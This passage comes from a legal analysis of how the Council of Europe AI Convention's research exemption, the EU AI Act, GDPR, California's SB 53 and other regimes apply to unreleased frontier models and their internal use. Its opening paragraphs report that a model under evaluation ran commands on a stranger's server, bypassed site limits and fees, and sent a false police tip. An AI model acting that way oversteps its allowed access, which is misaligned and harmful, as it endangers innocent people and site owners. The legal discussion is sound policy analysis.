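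The Convention did not apply to any of this, since it is not in force and the United States has not ratified it. If it had applied, it would have covered the police case even without the testing exception, because the research exemption for Haiku 4.5 had ended once the model was public. It was already public in October 2025, when the software developer Simon Willison quoted from its system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

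An unreleased model doing the same task would fall under the treaty only through the exception, which would very probably apply. A false tip can direct detectives towards an innocent person. Nobody acted on this one, but the exception requires only the potential for interference, which came from letting a model choose its own tasks on random live websites.

Some of the other behaviour in Anthropic's report less clearly threatens rights. Running commands on a stranger's server could expose personal data, but avoiding a fee mainly costs the owner money, and using a URL shortener does not in itself harm anyone. Since the exception concerns how a test is carried out, a Party should probably judge the evaluation as a whole, including what the model could plausibly have done with its access.

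*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the Norwegian laboratory did the same, most of its evaluations would be exempt again. This seems sensible, because the laboratory would regain the exemption by making its tests safer.

### Use by the laboratory's own staff

Internal deployment is the hardest stage to classify, because its classification depends on the undefined phrase "made available for use". The phrase could require a developer to provide the system to someone outside the organisation, or it could cover letting anyone use the system for real work, including the developer's own staff.

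The supply reading has some support in paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, which separates "supply/making the systems available for use" from deployment. The slash suggests that making a system available means supplying it, and people normally supply things to others. On this reading, a laboratory that keeps its model to itself would have deployed it without making it available. This is less odd given that, according to the same paragraph, the stages do not have to occur in order.

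The use reading better fits the ordinary meaning of Article 3(3), which refers to use, not to customers or a market. A model that hundreds of employees rely on every day is available for use in any normal sense. The supply reading also produces an odd result for public authorities, because a tax office that built its own fraud detector and gave it to nobody else would never have made it available for use, even while using it on taxpayers.

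The tax office could not plausibly claim the exemption, because looking for tax fraud is not research on AI. The same argument applies to many internal uses at a laboratory. A laboratory that uses its unreleased model to screen job applicants is not doing research and development on the model, so the Convention probably applies on either reading.

AI research is different because employees who use the model to write code or run experiments for its successor are doing research and development on a system that is certainly not available yet. On the supply reading, the exemption covers both models. On the use reading, the treaty applies to the operation of the current model but still exempts the development of its successor, and the two would be hard to separate when the same work is part of both.

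The drafting history can support either side. When the negotiators dropped the words "otherwise used" from the July 2023 draft, they may have accepted that developers would use systems before supplying them, or they may have thought the words unnecessary because a system in use is already available.

The use reading seems somewhat better for routine use across a company, mainly because of the plain wording. But a few researchers trying out a new model are still testing it, and there is no obvious point at which testing becomes routine use, so a court that wanted a clear line might prefer the supply reading.

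If the supply reading is correct, the testing exception could still bring some internal deployment into scope. A laboratory that watches how its model behaves while employees work with it is doing something like testing, and Anthropic's report shows that internal use can affect outsiders. But on this reasoning, a laboratory that does not monitor its model has a better claim to the exemption, which gives laboratories an incentive not to monitor. Tampering with safety research is also hard to fit into the exception, because any effect on people's rights would come later, perhaps through a different model.

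Under both readings, the laboratory makes the model available when it gives selected customers access. Calling the customers "beta testers" should not change this if they rely on the model for real work. Giving access to an outside evaluator such as Irregular is different, because the evaluator receives the model only to test it.

Once a laboratory releases a model publicly, the exemption clearly no longer covers it, but by then the laboratory is usually working on the next one, which is exempt. At any given time, the Convention may therefore apply least to the laboratory's most capable model.

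### What deleting the exemption would change

If Article 3(3) were deleted, Norway would have to apply the treaty's principles to the Norwegian laboratory's pretraining, and could require risk management from the design stage instead of only by the time of release. The treaty would cover internal deployment however "made available for use" is interpreted. Norway could still adjust its measures to the level of risk, and under paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report those measures may include legally non-binding guidance.

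Much less would change in a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private actors, as Ukraine has. It would have to address the risks of development too, but voluntary measures might be enough. Anthropic, for example, already publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy, and a government could cite such a practice. Reporting would change more definitely because, as Ævarsdóttir explains, Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years on what it is doing, including about private actors. Those reports would have to cover risks before release.

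In the European Union, the change would be small at first, because the EU's declaration leaves out development. The word "using" in the declaration might include internal deployment, but training would remain excluded unless the EU amended the declaration. As Stoyanova notes, the EU will implement the Convention exclusively through its own laws. The requirements of those laws therefore matter more to laboratories there.

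The treaty would not affect American laboratories unless the United States ratified it. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them. If those reports are accurate and the United States did ratify, it would probably choose "other appropriate measures".

The rule that lets each Party choose its own measures for companies limits the treaty's reach over private laboratories more than the research exemption in Article 3(3) does. The Parliamentary Assembly called that rule a "significant loophole". If every Party had to apply the main chapters to companies, laboratories would have to meet the treaty's standards for each model they released, in principle including its design and development, even if Article 3(3) stayed. Deleting Article 3(3) but leaving Parties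 free to choose their measures would do less to bring laboratories under the treaty.

By contrast, each Party must apply the Convention in full to laboratories that belong to the state or work for it under contract. If a government trained its own frontier model, the research exemption would be the main obstacle to applying the treaty before the model's release, unless the national security or defence exclusions also covered the project.

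## Which other laws reach AI models before release

Many ordinary laws apply to AI models before release, including to work that Article 3(3) exempts from the Convention. A company that breaks into someone's server during a test may commit a crime. In the EU, a laboratory that trains a model on personal data has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) from the time it collects the data, and national data protection authorities can fine it if it doesn't. The GDPR therefore covers much of the privacy risk in data collection and training, the work that the research exemption most clearly removes from the Convention.

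However, data protection law is not designed to deal with a model that can attack computer networks or sabotage safety research. The relevant laws for those risks are the ones written for AI.

### The EU's declaration and its AI Act

The EU will carry out the Convention mainly through its AI Act. The final version of the EU's private-sector declaration, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), keeps the three terms of the June 2025 draft: placing on the market, making available and using. The memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) replaced "making available" with "putting into service" in its paraphrase, which is easy to mistake for the declaration itself.

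The difference matters for internal deployment. In the AI Act, "making available on the market" means supplying a system to others commercially, while "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use. If the declaration's terms have the same meaning as in the Act, the word "using" is the only one that covers a company's use of its own system.

The memorandum justifies relying on the AI Act partly by saying that both texts exclude research, which is only broadly true. The Act has two research exclusions. Both appear unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act after the July 2026 amendments.

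Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. The Convention has no real counterpart, because this exclusion can continue to apply after a system is in use. A protein-folding model that a university builds and uses only for science could stay outside the Act permanently. A commercial laboratory that also plans to sell its model can hardly claim that research is the sole purpose.

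Article 2(8) is the closer match to Article 3(3). It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before someone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing.

The Convention therefore covers a test if it could interfere with rights, while the Act covers a test if it takes place in real-world conditions. When the hospital with the triage model sends identifiable records to a contractor for a test on old cases, the Convention probably applies, but the Act excludes the work as laboratory testing and leaves it to the GDPR. A harmless trial on informed volunteers in a real clinic falls outside the Convention but within the Act.

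Article 60 of the Act sets strict conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The national market surveillance authority must approve the developer's testing plan, though the plan normally counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The authority can also inspect without notice. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once, for up to another six.

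These conditions are much more concrete than anything in the Convention, but they would do little to constrain a frontier model given access to the live internet. A general web-browsing agent is not normally a high-risk system, so its developer would not need a plan or approval under Article 60. The EU has also postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as hiring tools as high-risk, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 60 may have little practical effect before then.

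### Duties that can begin during training

For frontier models, the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is more important. The Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends.

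Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to its guidelines as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land.

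It is unclear how these duties fit with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. The specific duties in Articles 52 and 55 probably prevail over this general exclusion when a developer intends to market the model in the EU. Reading them as conditions of release, like the tests required by Article 16 of the Convention, would not account for the notification, which can fall due months before release, or for cybersecurity, since a model can be stolen before release. However, the Act does not state outright that the specific duties prevail, and a company fined for something it did during training would raise Article 2(8) in its defence.

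The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must have a safety framework before release and must judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment. The law firm BCLP adds that they must send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before placing the model on the market, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

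The Code is more useful as a guide to what regulators expect than as a source of obligations. The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid by a formal act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". Breaching the duties in the Act itself, however, can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

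### If the model never reaches the EU market

All this assumes that the developer plans to release the model. The Act's definition of a provider covers someone who places a general-purpose model on the market or puts an AI *system* into service, but it does not mention putting a *model* into service. A company that keeps its model to itself therefore does not seem to be the provider of a general-purpose model. It may still have duties for a system built on the model, such as one it uses to screen job applicants, but the duties on systemic risk would not apply.

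Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the opposite view. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This suggests that an in-house coding assistant built on a frontier model could bring the model under Article 55.

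A model that stays inside the company is probably outside the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The contrary argument is reasonable, but it relies on a recital, which is not binding, and the same recital excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. The operative text seems stronger. Article 3 defines placing on the market as making a model available on the Union market, which means commercial supply.

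The July 2026 amendments did not settle this. They gave the AI Office exclusive power over certain AI systems and their deployers "within the same undertaking", so the EU's legislators plainly had some in-house use in mind. But this power concerns who supervises the systems and creates no new duty for models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 and expressly addresses internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. The main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

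A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights, reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

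SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use is not deployment. This resembles the supply reading of "made available for use" in the Convention, but California added separate duties for internal use, so it did not need to define "deploy" more broadly.

The law has two important limits. First, it mostly lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, then holds them to what they have written. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Second, the law is concerned with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a model sent a false murder tip to the police, its developer would almost certainly not have to report it. Developers must report even the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death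 or injury, whereas the EU's Code requires them to report a serious breach whether or not it harms anyone.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers, including duties that cover their internal use of models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, where the limit drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Both laws could face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

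### The White House accord and the United Kingdom

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

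These commitments apply to the company whether or not it has released a product, so an auditor could in principle examine a model that only employees use. Whether auditors will do so depends on the standards and on what access the companies give them. The accord is not law, but a company that breaks its promise may suffer politically or commercially.

The United Kingdom, which signed the Convention the day it opened for signature, seems to have no binding rule aimed at frontier models before release. Its AI Security Institute tests some unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. General laws on data protection, computer misuse and discrimination apply to AI developers as they do to any company.

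### One model under each regime

Suppose a company has offices in Europe and California and annual revenue of $2 billion. It trains a model using 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its employees use the model to write code and run AI experiments. The company has not offered the model to anyone else and has no plans to.

| Regime | What triggers the duties | Can they apply before release? | Do they cover this model? | Who enforces them? |
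|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention, in a Party that applies it fully to companies | Activities in the lifecycle of risky systems | Only for risky testing | Training no, internal use unclear | National oversight bodies |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Computing power or capabilities, and marketing in the EU | Yes, if the developer plans to market the model | Probably not | AI Office |
| GDPR | Handling personal data | Yes | Yes, for personal data only | Data protection authorities |
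| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and revenue for the main duties | Yes | No, the model is too small | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes | No, the model is too small | New York's attorney general |
| White House accord | A company's agreement | Yes | Possibly, if the company has signed | Nobody, in law |
| UK law | No rule specific to frontier models | General law only | General law only | The ordinary regulators |

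No AI-specific law in the table clearly applies to the model. It is above the EU's threshold but not on the market, and although it is used internally, it is below California's threshold.

If the company had used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SB 53 would apply from the start of training, and the company would have to explain publicly how it manages the risks of internal use. If it decided to sell the smaller model in Europe instead, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and document how it had trained and tested the model. The developers of the most capable models are likely to be above both thresholds and to have products on the European market, so they already have some duties before release, even though the Convention exempts frontier development.

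These laws mostly do not address how internal use affects human rights. The American state laws cover internal use but are about catastrophes. The EU's duties on systemic risk include risks to fundamental rights, but they depend on a model being placed on the market. If an unreleased model gave a company's managers biased advice about their staff, employment and data protection law would apply, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems might too once they take effect.

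### What a Party could do by itself

Article 22 of the Convention allows wider protection, so a Party that objects to the research exemption can go further in its own law without renegotiating the exemption. It could treat routine internal use as making a system available, or require laboratories to assess risks and secure model weights from the start of training. Article 26 already requires each Party to have an independent body with adequate powers to oversee compliance with the Convention, and the Party could have that body enforce the wider rules too.

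If the United Kingdom ratifies, it would do this through an ordinary act of Parliament, and SB 53 is a workable template for the provisions on internal use. The EU could close its main gap with a fairly small amendment that extends the definition of a provider to anyone who puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk into service for their own use. That would make the last part of recital 97 binding. However, the political direction in 2026 was towards simplifying the AI Act, so such an amendment looks unlikely soon.

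Individual EU countries have less freedom. The AI Act generally harmonises the rules fully, so national governments cannot simply add their own. A government could argue that it can still regulate research, since Article 2(8) leaves research outside the Act. But a laboratory would rely on recital 1, which describes the Act as preventing national restrictions on the development of AI systems unless the Act authorises them.

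A Party acting alone also has little power over laboratories abroad. It can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, as the EU does, but this gives it no control over a model that a foreign company never sells there. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, so American law matters more for their unreleased models than any measure a European Party can take under Article 22.
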